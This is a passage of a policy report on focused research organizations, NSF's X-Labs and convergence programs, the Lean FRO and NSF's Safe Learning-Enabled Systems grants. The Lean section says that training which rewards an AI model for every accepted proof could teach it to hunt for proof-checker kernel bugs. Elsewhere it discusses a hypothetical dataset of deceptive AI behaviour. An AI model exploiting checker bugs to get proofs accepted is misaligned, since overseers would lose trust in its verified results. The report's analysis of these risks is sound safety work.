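| EvE Bio | Map the effects of existing drugs on human proteins | The largest public dataset on how approved drugs interact with human receptor proteins |
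| Forest Neurotech | Measure and alter brain activity with minimally invasive ultrasound | The first images of human brain activity from an ultrasound chip |
| IMPRINT | Read the history of chronic diseases from immune cells | A statistical model of how one type of immune cell develops |

Convergent defines real success as a change across a whole field, like the one that followed the Human Genome Project. None of these results meets that standard yet, and it would be unfair to expect that of organizations a few years old. Lean, an FRO that builds software for mathematics, has probably come closest.

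Marblestone and colleagues do not name any FRO that failed or closed early, but they do admit to problems. Some founders found it hard to make quick decisions, release a product before it was perfect or manage a growing staff. Fast-moving projects sometimes needed more money halfway through, when it was hardest to raise. Convergent has also had to help FROs replace executives and change long-term strategy, but without names and dates, outsiders cannot tell how often this happened or whether it worked. The clearest change of course on record is Convergent's own move away from DARPA-style milestones.

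Rodriques warns that founders commonly assume secure funding lets them focus on the work and stop publishing or talking to funders, which deprives them of feedback. His warning, and the many methods that FROs have released as preprints, complicate Wu's description of FRO products as "neither profitable nor publishable". FRO staff may not need papers for promotion, but they still benefit from outside criticism.

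Convergent Research reports that it has raised almost $400 million from more than 30 funders for "almost a dozen" FROs. If all the money went to 10 or 11 organizations, the average would be $36 million to $40 million each. The funders include Wellcome, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and two US government bodies, including ARPA-E. This is good evidence that Marblestone and Gamick can persuade a wide range of people to back the idea, but not that the FROs have succeeded scientifically.

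Most published assessments come from people with a stake in the model. Marblestone and Gamick run Convergent. The Federation of American Scientists published the original proposal, and Correa says he helped to champion it. Their account of the results may be accurate, but they chose which results to mention. The historical precedents have the same selection problem. Correa cites the brain institute that Paul Allen founded in 2003 with $100 million, whose atlas of gene activity in the mouse brain became a foundation for later federal research. It shows what a coordinated team can do, but he picked it because it succeeded.

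Nobody has compared FROs with similar projects organized in other ways. E11's founders might have built the same tools more slowly at a university, or a company might have developed PTI's methods and sold them. Convergent could start such a comparison by tracking the strongest applicants it turned down for the ARIA residency. Some will probably pursue their ideas with ordinary grants or venture capital, and their progress would show roughly what happens without a FRO. With so few FROs, even a fair comparison could detect only a very large difference.

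### From Tech Labs to X-Labs

Governments have started to copy the model before this evidence exists. Britain has given initial support to Bind Research, an FRO that studies proteins without a fixed shape, which are hard to target with drugs. In December 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) made a much larger commitment when it announced an initiative called Tech Labs. Zhang (2025), in *NSF to Issue Large, ‘Flexible’ Grants to Nontraditional Teams*, reported that each team could receive $10 million to $50 million a year for at least four years.

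NSF launched the initiative in May 2026 under a new name, X-Labs, with $1.5 billion over the next decade. The name had appeared in *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs*, a proposal by the think tank IFP for 25 independent research organizations. Adam Russell, the ARPA veteran who was cautious about the ARPA agencies' record, now runs X-Labs. He told Ruiz (2026), in *A New Model for Science Funding*, that he had followed the discussion since the early days of FROs and wanted to "bet on teams rather than bet on projects".

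NSF divides the funding into phases, with a go/no-go decision between them.

| Phase | Length | Expected maximum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 12 months | $1.5 million in total | Plan the work, budget and legal structure |
| 1 | 24 to 36 months | $50 million a year | Hire a mainly full-time team and build the technology |
| 2 | Varies | Not fixed in advance | Refine the technology or spin it off |

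NSF pays a team each time it completes a milestone, though the two sides can renegotiate the milestones. At the maximum rate, a three-year Phase 1 would cost $150 million, three times the top of Convergent's usual range. The whole $1.5 billion would pay for ten such projects.

To enter Phase 1, a team must pass an "autonomy factor test". The team must control its own spending, hiring, research direction and intellectual property without needing a parent institution's approval, and make decisions "in days not weeks". Its leaders must also work for it full time.

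X-Labs differ from FROs in two ways. NSF wants X-Labs to produce more than papers and datasets, ideally a technology ready for private investment. EvE Bio's main product is a dataset that anyone can use, so it might not qualify as an X-Lab. Rodriques had urged the government to support open tools even when they were far from commercial use, because companies already do well at developing tools that are closer to it. NSF can also renew a successful lab for a second phase and in some cases a third, whereas a FRO is meant to end.

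On 7 December 2026, NSF said it intended to make its first seven Phase 0 awards, all for scientific instruments. Convergent is behind one of them, Theia Labs, which wants to map proteins and sugars inside tissue one molecule at a time. MIT hosts another, the Living Intelligence Observatory, which is designing microscopes that use light to read the molecular state of cells. The seven awards can total at most $10.5 million, less than 1% of the initiative's budget. NSF originally planned to take one or two teams per topic beyond the first phase, and if it keeps to that plan, at least five of the seven will not advance.

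NSF has announced four more topics: quantum systems, AI for physical systems, "From Sequence to Function" and "Computation at the Limit of Physics". None is about AI safety, but in September 2026 the agency asked the public to suggest further topics.

### Why universities object

The angriest dispute is about money. In June 2026, Mervis reported in *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say* that NSF was cutting hundreds of basic science programs by 20% to 30% or more, although its total budget had fallen only 3%. His unnamed sources suspected the agency wanted the money for X-Labs. In Eos, van Deelen added that the 2026 budget had contained no funding for the initiative. Neal Lane, a former NSF director, called X-Labs a "terrible idea" in Physics World's *National Science Foundation’s X-Labs initiative draws fire as ‘terrible idea’* and accused the Trump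 administration of cutting basic research to pay for an experiment.

Correa replies that X-Labs uses only about 2% of NSF's research budget, and that the money comes from the directorate Congress created for this kind of work. That may be true, but it does not explain why the basic science programs lost so much more than the agency as a whole. NSF could settle the question by publishing where the money from those programs went.

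Universities also worry about their place in the system. Science's *NSF makes billion-dollar gamble on research with an economic payoff* reported that academics were unsure whether they were welcome. The award to MIT shows that a university can host a team at first, but by Phase 1 MIT would have to give up control of the lab's money, staff and inventions. To soften the effect on universities, the Federation of American Scientists has suggested that graduate students could work full time in a lab while their universities still received tuition fees, and that professors could join for a fixed term. NSF staff have said that a researcher could also stay on a university's payroll if the lab reimbursed the salary.

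Pierre Azoulay, who also studied the ARPA model, warns in a Science essay that independent institutes with block funding would develop hierarchies and patronage of their own (summarized in Pacheco-Torgal, 2026). He accepts that grants are bureaucratic and waste scientists' time, but they also let scientists change institutions and seek money from several sources, and they support graduate training.

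A FRO that shuts after five years has little time to become entrenched. The risk is greater with X-Labs, which NSF can renew, and with Convergent, which has no closing date and holds seats on the boards of the FROs it launches. FROs can also rely on universities to train their scientists, but if they replaced a large share of grants, someone else would have to pay to train the next generation.

Autonomy also makes public oversight harder. CASC (2026), a coalition of academic computing centres, supported the experiment but asked NSF for independent audits and clear criteria for choosing, continuing and ending labs. Six months later, R&D World's *NSF’s $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered* found that NSF had still not written the criteria for Phase 1, though one proposal deadline was weeks away. The agency was negotiating many terms separately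 with each team, which may help good teams but makes favouritism harder to detect. The risk is greater because the administration dismissed all 22 members of NSF's governing board in April 2026 and the agency has no permanent director.

Caleb Watney, who wrote the think tank's proposal, told Zhang that X-Labs would not be a true experiment "unless there's some way for the thing to fail". He wants NSF to collect data on whether the labs do better than ordinary grants would have. The agency could use the Phase 1 decision to do this by following both the teams it funds and those it rejects, using measures it chose before deciding.

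## Focused research organizations for mathematics and AI safety

Lean is a programming language in which people can write a mathematical proof and have a computer check every step. The Lean FRO, a focused research organization within Convergent Research, has developed and maintained it since 2023. Its work bears more directly on AI safety than any other FRO's, because the same software can check proofs about computer programs.

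### A statement and its proof

The factorial of a whole number is the product of all the numbers from 1 up to it, so the factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. The homepage, Lean FRO's *Lean Programming Language*, includes a short proof that factorials are always positive. A slightly simplified version looks like this:

```
def fact : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => 1
  | n + 1 => (n + 1) * fact n

theorem fact_pos (n : Nat) : 0 < fact n := by
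  induction n <;> grind [fact]
```

The first three lines define the function. The line beginning "theorem" is the claim that for every natural number n, fact n is greater than 0. The last line proves this by induction, showing that the claim holds for 0 and that if it holds for one number, it also holds for the next. For 0 the value is 1, which is positive. For n + 1 the value is n + 1 times fact n, a product of two positive numbers. A tool called `grind` fills in these details automatically.

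`grind` has to produce a complete proof in Lean's logic, and a separate program, the kernel, checks that proof. A mistake in `grind` would therefore not cause Lean to accept a false theorem.

The kernel does not check whether the statement matches what its writer meant. A function that returned 1 for every number would also satisfy this theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example using Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone might state this in Lean for natural numbers, forgetting that in Lean these include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement would be false, and nobody could prove it. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof.

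### Why Lean needed its own organization

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Leonardo de Moura created Lean at Microsoft in 2013 and persuaded the company to make it open source. In 2017 Mario Carneiro, then a graduate student, and Johannes Hölzl started Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Anyone who needs a theorem in Mathlib can cite it instead of proving it again. By 2021 mathematicians had used Lean to check a difficult proof by the Fields medalist Peter Scholze.

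Lean's growing popularity created a lot of work that does not help academics get promoted. The Sloan Foundation, which gave $1,967,868 towards the FRO, thought Lean still needed better automation, more capacity for large projects, an easier interface and a secure future. The foundation had learned years earlier that academic incentives are poorly suited to such tasks (Sloan Foundation's *Convergent Research* (2023)).

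A company could have paid engineers to do this work, but Lean was free, and few customers in 2023 would have paid for a proof checker. Development of the current version, Lean 4, began in April 2018, and it was officially released in September 2023, two months after the FRO was founded. Lean 4 was a major redesign, so the more than five years it took does not prove that Microsoft neglected Lean, but it was a long wait for people whose library depended on it.

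### Money, staff and software

De Moura founded the FRO with Sebastian Ullrich, who leads its engineering. They had five years to make Lean faster, easier to use, better documented and able to support itself financially. Convergent Research's *Lean FRO* lists more specific targets, including software that can handle proofs a million lines long.

Early donors included the Simons Foundation International and the Richard Merkin Foundation. In July 2025 Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $5 million. Amazon donated in July 2026, and Lean FRO's *About* describes that gift as the largest single donation in the organization's history, so it presumably exceeded Gerko's. Together with Sloan's grant, these gifts total roughly $12 million or more.

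Gerko's money pays for a team of five for three years, or about $330,000 per person per year if it covers all their costs. *Report from the FRO* (Breitner, 2025) lists about 20 staff. At the same rate, the whole organization would cost $6 million to $7 million a year, and five years with a full staff would fall within Convergent's usual range of $20 million to $50 million.

The team released 12 versions of Lean in 2025. Its engineers replaced the old compiler and cut the memory needed to open all of Mathlib from 6 gigabytes to 3. They also built `grind`, which appeared in Mathlib more than 2,800 times within five months of its release. In *The State of Lean*, De Moura (2026) counts more than 50 university courses that use Lean and over 90,000 installations of its main editing software since the start of 2024. Installations overstate the number of regular users, but these figures are high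 for a tool that few people outside universities had heard of.

*When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026) notes that de Moura is both the FRO's chief architect and a vice president at Amazon Web Services. Unusually, then, Amazon employs the FRO's technical leader and is also the FRO's largest single donor. The National Science Foundation would not allow such a second job in an X-Lab, whose leaders must work there full time. The arrangement has kept Lean's creator in charge, but it gives one company a good deal of potential influence over software that its competitors also use.

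### Thirteen million lines in eleven days

A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its models had written a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. It took 11 days and was 13 million lines long. Line counts exaggerate the difference, because AI models write longer proofs than necessary. Hales mentions an AI-written proof of about 500,000 lines that was later cut to about 200,000.

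Buzzard had been working on his own formal proof since 2023, and the FRO had made "critical support" for his project a goal for its second year. He congratulated Anthropic in Xena's *FLT* (2026). Anthropic's model had followed a 1995 account of the original argument, whereas he was formalizing a more modern one.

A month later OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code by Buzzard's count. For around 38 of those, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proves the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it does.

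Even an expert may struggle to check a statement. The start-up Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the success of Axiom's system in proving the statement the best evidence that it is right.

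That reasoning works for a famous theorem because mathematicians already know the theorem is true and a misstated version would probably be false, but nobody has that advantage with a new safety specification.

The kernel itself can also be exploited. In arguing for Safeguarded AI, Dalrymple assumed that a few hundred lines of code could check any proof, but Lean's official kernel has about 8,000. In August 2026 the FRO disclosed a bug that let some definitions bypass a necessary check. A second checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, but Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* warns that one malicious proof could exploit the kernel bug and a different one in nanoda at once, as a researcher named Kumar had demonstrated. Training that rewards an AI model for every accepted proof could teach it to look for such bugs.

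The FRO responded by shipping Lean with four additional kernels. Claude, supervised by an FRO engineer, wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel but not in the compiler that turns it into a working program. The engineer therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, so a false proof would now have to get past both versions.

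### How much credit belongs to the FRO?

| Achievement | Who did most of the work | The FRO's part |
|---|---|---|
| Moving Mathlib to Lean 4, completed July 2023 | The Lean community | Very little, since the FRO started that month |
| Growth of Mathlib to 2.5 million lines | More than 700 contributors | Faster software and some staff time |
| AI medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, 2024 and 2025 | Google DeepMind, Harmonic and others | Maintaining the language they used |
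| `grind` and the new compiler, 2025 | The FRO | Designed and built them |
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, September 2026 | Anthropic | Maintaining the language |
| Additional kernels, October 2026 | The FRO, outside developers and Claude | Built two and shipped all four |

Marblestone and colleagues credit the FRO with helping DeepMind's systems win a silver medal in 2024 and enabling Harmonic's gold-level performance a year later. The claim about DeepMind is fair, but its system also relied on Mathlib, which volunteers had been building for seven years. Outsiders have also improved Lean's core software. The largest single cut in 2025 to the computing needed to build Mathlib was 9.7%, and 8.1 percentage points of that came from a change by Jovan Gerbscheid, an outside contributor.

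AI companies might also have managed without Lean. In January 2026, Josef Urban reported that AI had written 130,000 lines of formal topology in two weeks using a different proof assistant. Alternatively, Amazon or Google might eventually have hired a team to maintain Lean.

The FRO probably helped Lean most by giving it a full-time team early, in 2023, before most of the companies that now depend on it had much reason to pay for one. It also kept the results open to everyone. A company with a single theorem to announce seems less likely to have done the FRO's work on independent kernels. However, Lean was already ahead of its rivals when the FRO took it over, so the FRO's success is weaker evidence about FROs that start from nothing.

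### Who will maintain Lean?

The FRO's five years end in mid-2028. Sloan expected the team to create a non-profit Lean Foundation, and the Lean FRO named the Rust and Linux foundations as models in its second-year roadmap. Companies that rely on Rust and Linux help pay for them. Lean now has similar supporters, since Harmonic has also become a donor.

But the organization's roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027 sets no date for the foundation. The organization now plans only six months ahead because the field changes so fast. Its workload is growing, and it also runs three AI projects. In Tau Ceti, mathematicians choose the targets and AI agents write the proofs. In Hex, the staff write specifications for algebra software, and AI agents write the software and prove it correct. Palomar is a public registry that records exactly which statement each proof establishes.

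All three are useful, and Hex is close to what a program on AI specifications would need. They also give a foundation more to maintain. Some Lean projects already exceed 50 million lines, and de Moura admits that the current method of rechecking proofs with outside kernels does not scale to that size.

If AI companies pay most of the foundation's costs, they will be funding the software that checks their own work. Open code and independent kernels reduce the risk of bias, because anyone can repeat a check. But donors could still steer staff towards the features they want, so the foundation would benefit from some money from donors without a commercial interest.

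### A British attempt at AI safety

ARIA's partnership with Convergent was a chance to try the FRO model on AI safety. Convergent planned to look for gaps in ARIA's opportunity spaces, which included mathematics for safe AI, and to "create a performer" for work that no existing group could take on. Convergent Research's *Announcing our new collaboration with ARIA as an Activation Partner* (2025) gives the goal as at least one new British FRO.

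One of the five teams in the ARIA residency was working on hardware-enabled governance of AI. This means building features into computer hardware that help enforce rules about AI or verify that developers follow them.

Suppose several countries require developers to report any training run that uses more than 10²⁶ operations. A secure module on each chip could count the chip's operations and sign the total with a secret key. An inspector could then check the signature without seeing the AI model or its training data.

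The modules would have to do more than count operations. A run of that size on 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take about 290 days, and each chip would record 10²² operations. But 10,000 chips that spent the same 290 days on thousands of unrelated small jobs would record the same totals. The modules would therefore also have to show which chips were working together, without revealing the work itself. They would also have to prevent an owner who has the chip in a private building and plenty of time from extracting the key.

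The project would need chip designers, cryptographers, security testers and people who understand how inspectors work. Chip makers have the engineers but little reason to develop restrictions on their own customers. An FRO could manufacture a design and pay a team to attack it, whereas a university group could publish one without doing either.

ARIA chose two teams for what it calls anchor funding, and they will work on neural interfaces and the resilience of ecosystems (ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026)). The hardware team was not chosen, but FROs often have several funders, so it could look elsewhere. Because there were only two places, the decision is weak evidence about whether AI safety suits the FRO model. It does show that a safety FRO has to compete with medicine and conservation when a funder covers many fields. A funder who cares mainly about AI safety could hold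 a separate competition.

Convergent is still interested, and Marblestone and colleagues write that it is investigating how FROs could help with cybersecurity, controlling AI systems and informed democratic deliberation, which could also help with the specification problem.

### Work that one team can finish

Much of AI safety cannot yet meet Marblestone's requirement that a FRO build something specific, but some of it can.

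A focused research organization could produce a public dataset of flawed specifications. Each entry would pair a requirement in ordinary language with a formal statement, and experts would record whether the two match. Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem could be the first entry. Developers could use the dataset to measure how often people and AI assistants notice a missing condition. If two experts each spent an hour on every entry, 5,000 entries would take 10,000 hours, or about six person-years. As with EvE Bio's drug tests, a single organization could ensure that all the experts apply the same standard.

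Another candidate is a testbed, for which a team could manufacture a few hundred of the secure modules described above and invite outsiders to break them. The result would be useful even if every module failed, because governments would learn not to base an agreement on that design.

A dataset of deceptive AI behaviour would be much riskier. Suppose a model tells a customer that a product is in stock because its instructions say so, although another document in its context contradicts them. Some researchers would call this deception, while others would call it a mistake or obedience to a bad instruction. An FRO would need to choose one definition to label thousands of examples consistently. If that definition later proved wrong, the field could be left with a popular dataset that measured the wrong thing. Small grants to several groups with competing definitions would be a better first step.

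Lean had a long period of this kind before it had a FRO. Bertrand Russell introduced type theory, the branch of logic that Lean is based on, in 1903. De Moura spent ten years developing Lean, and volunteers built a large library with it, before donors paid for a full-time team. By then the main questions were about speed, reliability and ease of use, which engineers could answer.

Hardware for AI governance is only partly at that stage. Engineers know how to sign data and make chips harder to tamper with, but governments have not agreed on which rules the chips should enforce. A FRO could still start by building a module that supports several sets of rules, as long as its founders did not also promise to get governments to agree.

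## Convergence research funding at the US National Science Foundation

A focused research organization needs a product that its founders can describe in advance. Convergence grants suit an earlier stage, when researchers from different fields still have to agree on what the problem is.

The term "convergence" became common in American science policy after the National Academies published *Convergence* in 2014, a report mainly about combining the life sciences with the physical sciences, computing and engineering. In 2016 NSF included "Growing Convergence Research" in its "Big Ideas", a list of long-term priorities. It later gave the same name to a grant program, which was still new when NSF's *Growing Convergence Research* invited proposals for May 2019.

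In its current call, *Growing Convergence Research (GCR)*, NSF expects researchers from different fields to frame the questions together from the start, which often doesn't happen in ordinary multidisciplinary projects.

Suppose a town wants rules for how an AI controller shares out electricity during a shortage. In a multidisciplinary project, a social choice theorist could design a way for residents to choose a rationing plan while a verification researcher developed a method for proving that the controller follows it. Each could publish without the other, but they might then find that residents had judged the plans by how fairly they treated sick people, while the proofs could only guarantee a limit on how long each street went without power. In a convergence project, they would first agree on what residents should vote on, perhaps the longest power cut allowed for a home with medical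 equipment. The theorist would have to accept a narrower set of options, and the verification researcher would have to prove something residents cared about.

Reviewers can count the departments on a proposal, but they have to guess whether the team will integrate its methods. NSF therefore asks GCR applicants for a "convergence management plan" that explains how the team will work together and measure its progress.

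### Two kinds of convergence grant

GCR has no set theme. Applicants can propose any problem that crosses the boundaries between NSF's directorates or divisions and needs researchers who do not usually work together. They must also show that no other NSF program would support the work. NSF staff use text-analysis software to help check this, and return a proposal without review if another program already covers its subject. This rule is unusually helpful for cross-cutting problems, whose lack of an obvious funder would normally count against them.

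A successful team receives up to $1.2 million over two years. Near the end of the second year, it submits a progress report and presents its work to a panel. If the panel finds "exceptional progress", the team can receive up to $2.4 million more over three years. This works like a go/no-go decision, except that the panel judges overall progress instead of applying a single test fixed in advance.

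NSF expects to spend $16 million a year on the program. If every team received the maximum, that would support either six new teams and three or four continuing ones each year, or ten new teams and one or two continuing ones. NSF therefore cannot start many collaborations and also sustain a good share of them unless it gives teams less money.

The grants are also small for work that needs engineers. Four research groups sharing $1.2 million over two years would each get $150,000 a year, enough after overheads for perhaps one junior researcher per group. The groups could work out how to turn residents' preferences into a specification, but they could not hire a team of programmers to build the software.

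NSF launched the Convergence Accelerator in 2019 to help put research into practical use. NSF first collected ideas for topics and chose a few as "tracks". Teams then proposed solutions to problems within a track. According to NSF's 2023 call, the program combined research with methods more common in start-ups, such as interviewing possible users and designing a product around their needs. NSF grouped the teams into cohorts that trained together. At the end of the first phase, the teams pitched their ideas, and NSF chose a smaller number of teams for the second. In the 2021 round, the first phase paid up to $750,000 for nine months and the second up to $5 million for two years.

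| | Growing Convergence Research | Convergence Accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem | Applicants | NSF chose the theme, applicants the solution |
| First phase | Two years | About nine months, with training |
| Decision to continue | Progress report and presentation to a panel | Pitch and a second proposal |
| Second phase | Up to three years | About two years |
| Intended result | New methods and research communities | A technology or service that people use |
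| Status in December 2026 | Open for proposals | No new awards |

The Accelerator would have made a team working on AI specifications talk to grid operators early, which GCR encourages but does not require. But nine months is very little time to develop a common language among lawyers, theorists and engineers who have never worked together. GCR's first phase suits such a team better, and the Accelerator would have been more useful once the team had a method to turn into a product.

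In its call for Growing Convergence Research (GCR) proposals, NSF names the Convergence Accelerator among the places where successful teams might go next. GCR does not renew projects, and past recipients can apply again only with a substantially different topic.

### What remains after 2025 and 2026

NSF had planned to turn the Convergence Accelerator into ten regional programs, and its *Regional Expansion Events* schedules events until autumn 2027. However, NSF now lists the Accelerator among programs that are inactive or no longer make new awards. The list also includes ReDDDoT, a program for technologies that promote public well-being and reduce possible harm.

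NSF has since started a similarly named initiative, Tech Accelerators, with a narrower purpose. GovCIO Media's *NSF's Tech Accelerators Aim to Bridge the Valley of Death* explains that the accelerators will help researchers win customers, license inventions and attract private investment. The first four will cover agriculture, materials, the ocean and scientific instruments. A free tool for writing AI specifications would not fit any of these themes.

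NSF has so far kept its Growing Convergence Research (GCR) program, although NSF (2026) planned to cut its calls for proposals from more than 200 to 100 or fewer. The program's listing, *Growing Convergence Research (GCR)* (2024), which NSF updated in October 2026, gives 8 February 2027 as the next deadline and ten as the expected number of awards.

An open call does not guarantee funding. Van Deelen reported that by June 2026 NSF had made only about half as many awards as at the same point a year earlier. Zhang (2026) reports in *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF* that the administration has also asked Congress to cut the agency's funding by 54% for 2027. GCR teams that started in 2025 will reach their second-phase decision in 2027.

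A reorganization has also made it harder to apply GCR's rule that projects can qualify by crossing a division boundary. NSF is replacing the divisions within its directorates with clusters of sections, according to AERA's *NSF Unveils Reorganization and Updates to Merit Review Criteria* (2026). Applicants who planned to rely on this rule will need to know which boundaries now count.

Brian Stone, who is performing the director's duties at NSF, concedes that ordinary review may not be the best way to identify projects that cross disciplines. Stone (2026), in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, announces experiments with "Golden Tickets", which let one reviewer champion a proposal that the rest of the panel might reject. This is much like ranking ARPA-E's proposals by their highest score. It could help proposals that mix fields, but one on AI specifications would still need a reviewer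 who understood enough of its fields to champion it.

NSF is also letting its program officers decide how many reviews a proposal needs. NSF (2025) hopes this will speed up decisions and encourage interdisciplinary ideas. It has usually asked three to ten outside experts to judge each proposal. If a project combines law, social choice, verification and machine learning, three specialists would leave one field uncovered, and two would leave half. Speeding up review by using fewer experts could therefore make it easier to fund a project with a serious flaw in one of its fields.

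### Mixed disciplines and scattered teams

Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler, who study how research groups work together, found that distance and institutional boundaries caused such teams more trouble than differences between disciplines did.

Their first study covered 62 collaborations that NSF funded through one program in 1998 and 1999. *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, a reading list from the evolution research centre NESCent, includes a summary. Projects whose lead researchers came from more disciplines reported as many positive outcomes as those with fewer disciplines. Projects whose lead researchers came from more universities were significantly less well coordinated and reported fewer positive outcomes. Bringing distant researchers together in person reduced the problem only slightly.

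In *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, Cummings and Kiesler (2007) studied 491 NSF collaborations. Projects did better at producing knowledge, building tools and training students when the researchers divided responsibilities clearly and shared knowledge. Teams spread across more universities did less of both and achieved less, and their weaker coordination statistically accounted for the gap in outcomes.

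The number of relationships to manage grows quickly with the number of universities, from one between two universities to ten among five. Distance also makes informal conversation rarer and misunderstandings more common. Cummings (2010) later began to examine differences between institutions, including which journals they value, how they treat authorship and whether they promote people for interdisciplinary work. A legal scholar and a computer scientist may both want to finish a specification, but the legal scholar may need a long single-author article while the computer scientist needs several short conference papers.

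The results do not rule out drawbacks to mixing disciplines, because both studies covered projects that had already won funding. If review panels are harder on proposals that mix fields, as the Australian figures suggest, the ones that succeed may be unusually good, which could hide the drawbacks. Researchers also reported their own outcomes in the first study, and projects with more universities may have taken on harder problems. Video calls and shared documents have also improved since 1999, though they do not change promotion rules.

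Even with these limits, the studies suggest that a team from four departments of one university may be easier to run than a team of four computer scientists at different universities. They also suggest that if the best people are far apart, the grant should pay for someone to coordinate them. DARPA's managers and their contractors do much of this coordination, and a focused research organization avoids much of it by putting everyone on one staff. In GCR, the researchers have to do it themselves, alongside their teaching.

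Neither study compares convergence grants with ordinary ones, so neither can show whether the grants change what researchers do. Colatat's finding that DARPA-funded research involved more novel collaborations is closer to such evidence, but DARPA manages its projects much more actively than NSF does. NSF could test this better with GCR by checking, after five years, whether researchers on teams that narrowly won a first-phase grant use each other's methods more than researchers on teams that narrowly missed one.

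### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF's main attempt to fund AI safety research was the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) program. A learning-enabled system is any system with a machine-learning component, such as a self-driving car or software that recommends medical treatment. NSF ran SLES with the philanthropies Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The budget was $20 million over two years, and Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant towards it because it was concerned about risks from advanced AI.

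The donors had little control over how NSF spent the money. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF's call for proposals, said that the agency would run the peer review and make the decisions itself. Donors' staff could observe the process and read anonymous reviews, but could not take part in a proposal even as unpaid collaborators. Open Philanthropy gained a larger budget and the use of NSF's reputation and reviewers, but gave up the power to choose projects. Whether the donation increased spending on AI safety depends on what NSF would have funded without it.

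NSF offered Foundation grants of up to $800,000 for three years and Synergy grants of up to $1.5 million for four. It refused proposals that would improve safety only as a side effect of making a system more accurate. This was sensible because almost any machine-learning researcher could otherwise have relabelled ordinary work as safety research. NSF also excluded work on defending systems against attackers.

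Every proposal had to include four sections on safety, and NSF returned proposals missing any of them. For example, a team might have proposed to study a delivery drone that uses a camera and a neural network to find a clear place to land.

1. **Components.** The team describes the neural network and explains why the drone needs one.
2. **Rationale.** It says in plain language what safety means for the whole system. The drone might be allowed to land on a person at most once in a million deliveries.
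3. **Safety Plan.** It lists the conditions under which the limit should hold, such as daylight and light wind, and describes software that can check whether the drone meets it.
4. **Validation.** It explains how it will test these methods in simulations and prototypes. Synergy teams had to experiment on a real system, though a small-scale version was enough.

To be 95% confident from test flights alone that the drone has an accident less than once in a million deliveries, the team would need about three million deliveries without an accident. Most of the evidence would have to come from mathematical analysis and simulation, with real flights to check the assumptions. NSF therefore asked for "rigorous evidence", which could be a proof or an analysis supported by experiments.

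These requirements are stricter than those of an ordinary machine-learning grant, where a higher score on a standard test may be enough. But NSF checked the plan for producing evidence before making the award, and the awards had no second phase that depended on the results. Teams had to submit annual reports, but the awards had no equivalent of GCR's two-year panel, and NSF program officers did not manage projects as ARPA-E's program directors do.

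### Who took up the work

In 2023 NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, two more than it had planned to fund each year. Most concerned robots, vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Princeton researchers planned a supervisor that monitors a robot's actions and intervenes when necessary. Virginia Tech and Berkeley worked on power systems facing rare events. A University of Virginia team planned to generate unusual but realistic traffic situations to find failures in self-driving software, then improve the software to prevent them from recurring. Harvard's project was about generative AI such as ChatGPT, and a joint project by UCLA and the University of Illinois was about AI that generates a sequence of outputs.

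The second round was much the same. CPS-VO, a website for researchers who study computer-controlled physical systems, lists two of the round's awards, both running until September 2027. Tianyi Zhang, a software researcher at Purdue, is developing ways to test and repair self-driving software in near-collisions. Kyriakos Vamvoudakis, a control theorist at Georgia Tech, is combining machine-learning methods that use an explicit model of their surroundings with methods that do not.

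Some projects did combine specialities. Mallon (2023) reports in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* that the University of Pennsylvania won one grant of each size. One project brought together experts in reinforcement learning, formal methods, machine-learning theory and robotics. These groups have different standards of evidence. A formal-methods researcher may want a proof for every possible input, while a roboticist may be satisfied with many successful trials. Getting them to agree on one guarantee is real integration, even if they could all work in the same engineering school.

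None of NSF's 11 project summaries mentions a lawyer, philosopher or social scientist. UCLA and Illinois hoped to align AI systems with "human values and societal norms", but NSF describes their work as developing algorithms. Six of the 11 projects involved more than one university. By Cummings and Kiesler's findings, NSF was funding teams that were harder to coordinate because they were spread across universities, without bringing in the most distant disciplines.

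This largely resulted from how NSF designed the program. All three divisions that ran it belonged to the computing directorate, and applicants did not have to include another discipline. They had to define safety but could choose the definition themselves. The drone team could set an acceptable risk of one accident in a million without asking the people who live under its flight path. The call helped with the half of the specification problem that concerns proof, but let the engineers decide who sets the acceptable risk.

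Researchers in the program recognized that it drew on a narrow range of disciplines. In February 2025 Rajeev Alur, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, organized a workshop for SLES researchers and others. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) notes that most SLES investigators came from control theory, formal methods or the study of computer-controlled physical systems. The organizers therefore invited many specialists in machine-learning theory and language models. Two years after the call, the report describes researchers from different communities as "just beginning" to work on AI safety from their own perspectives.

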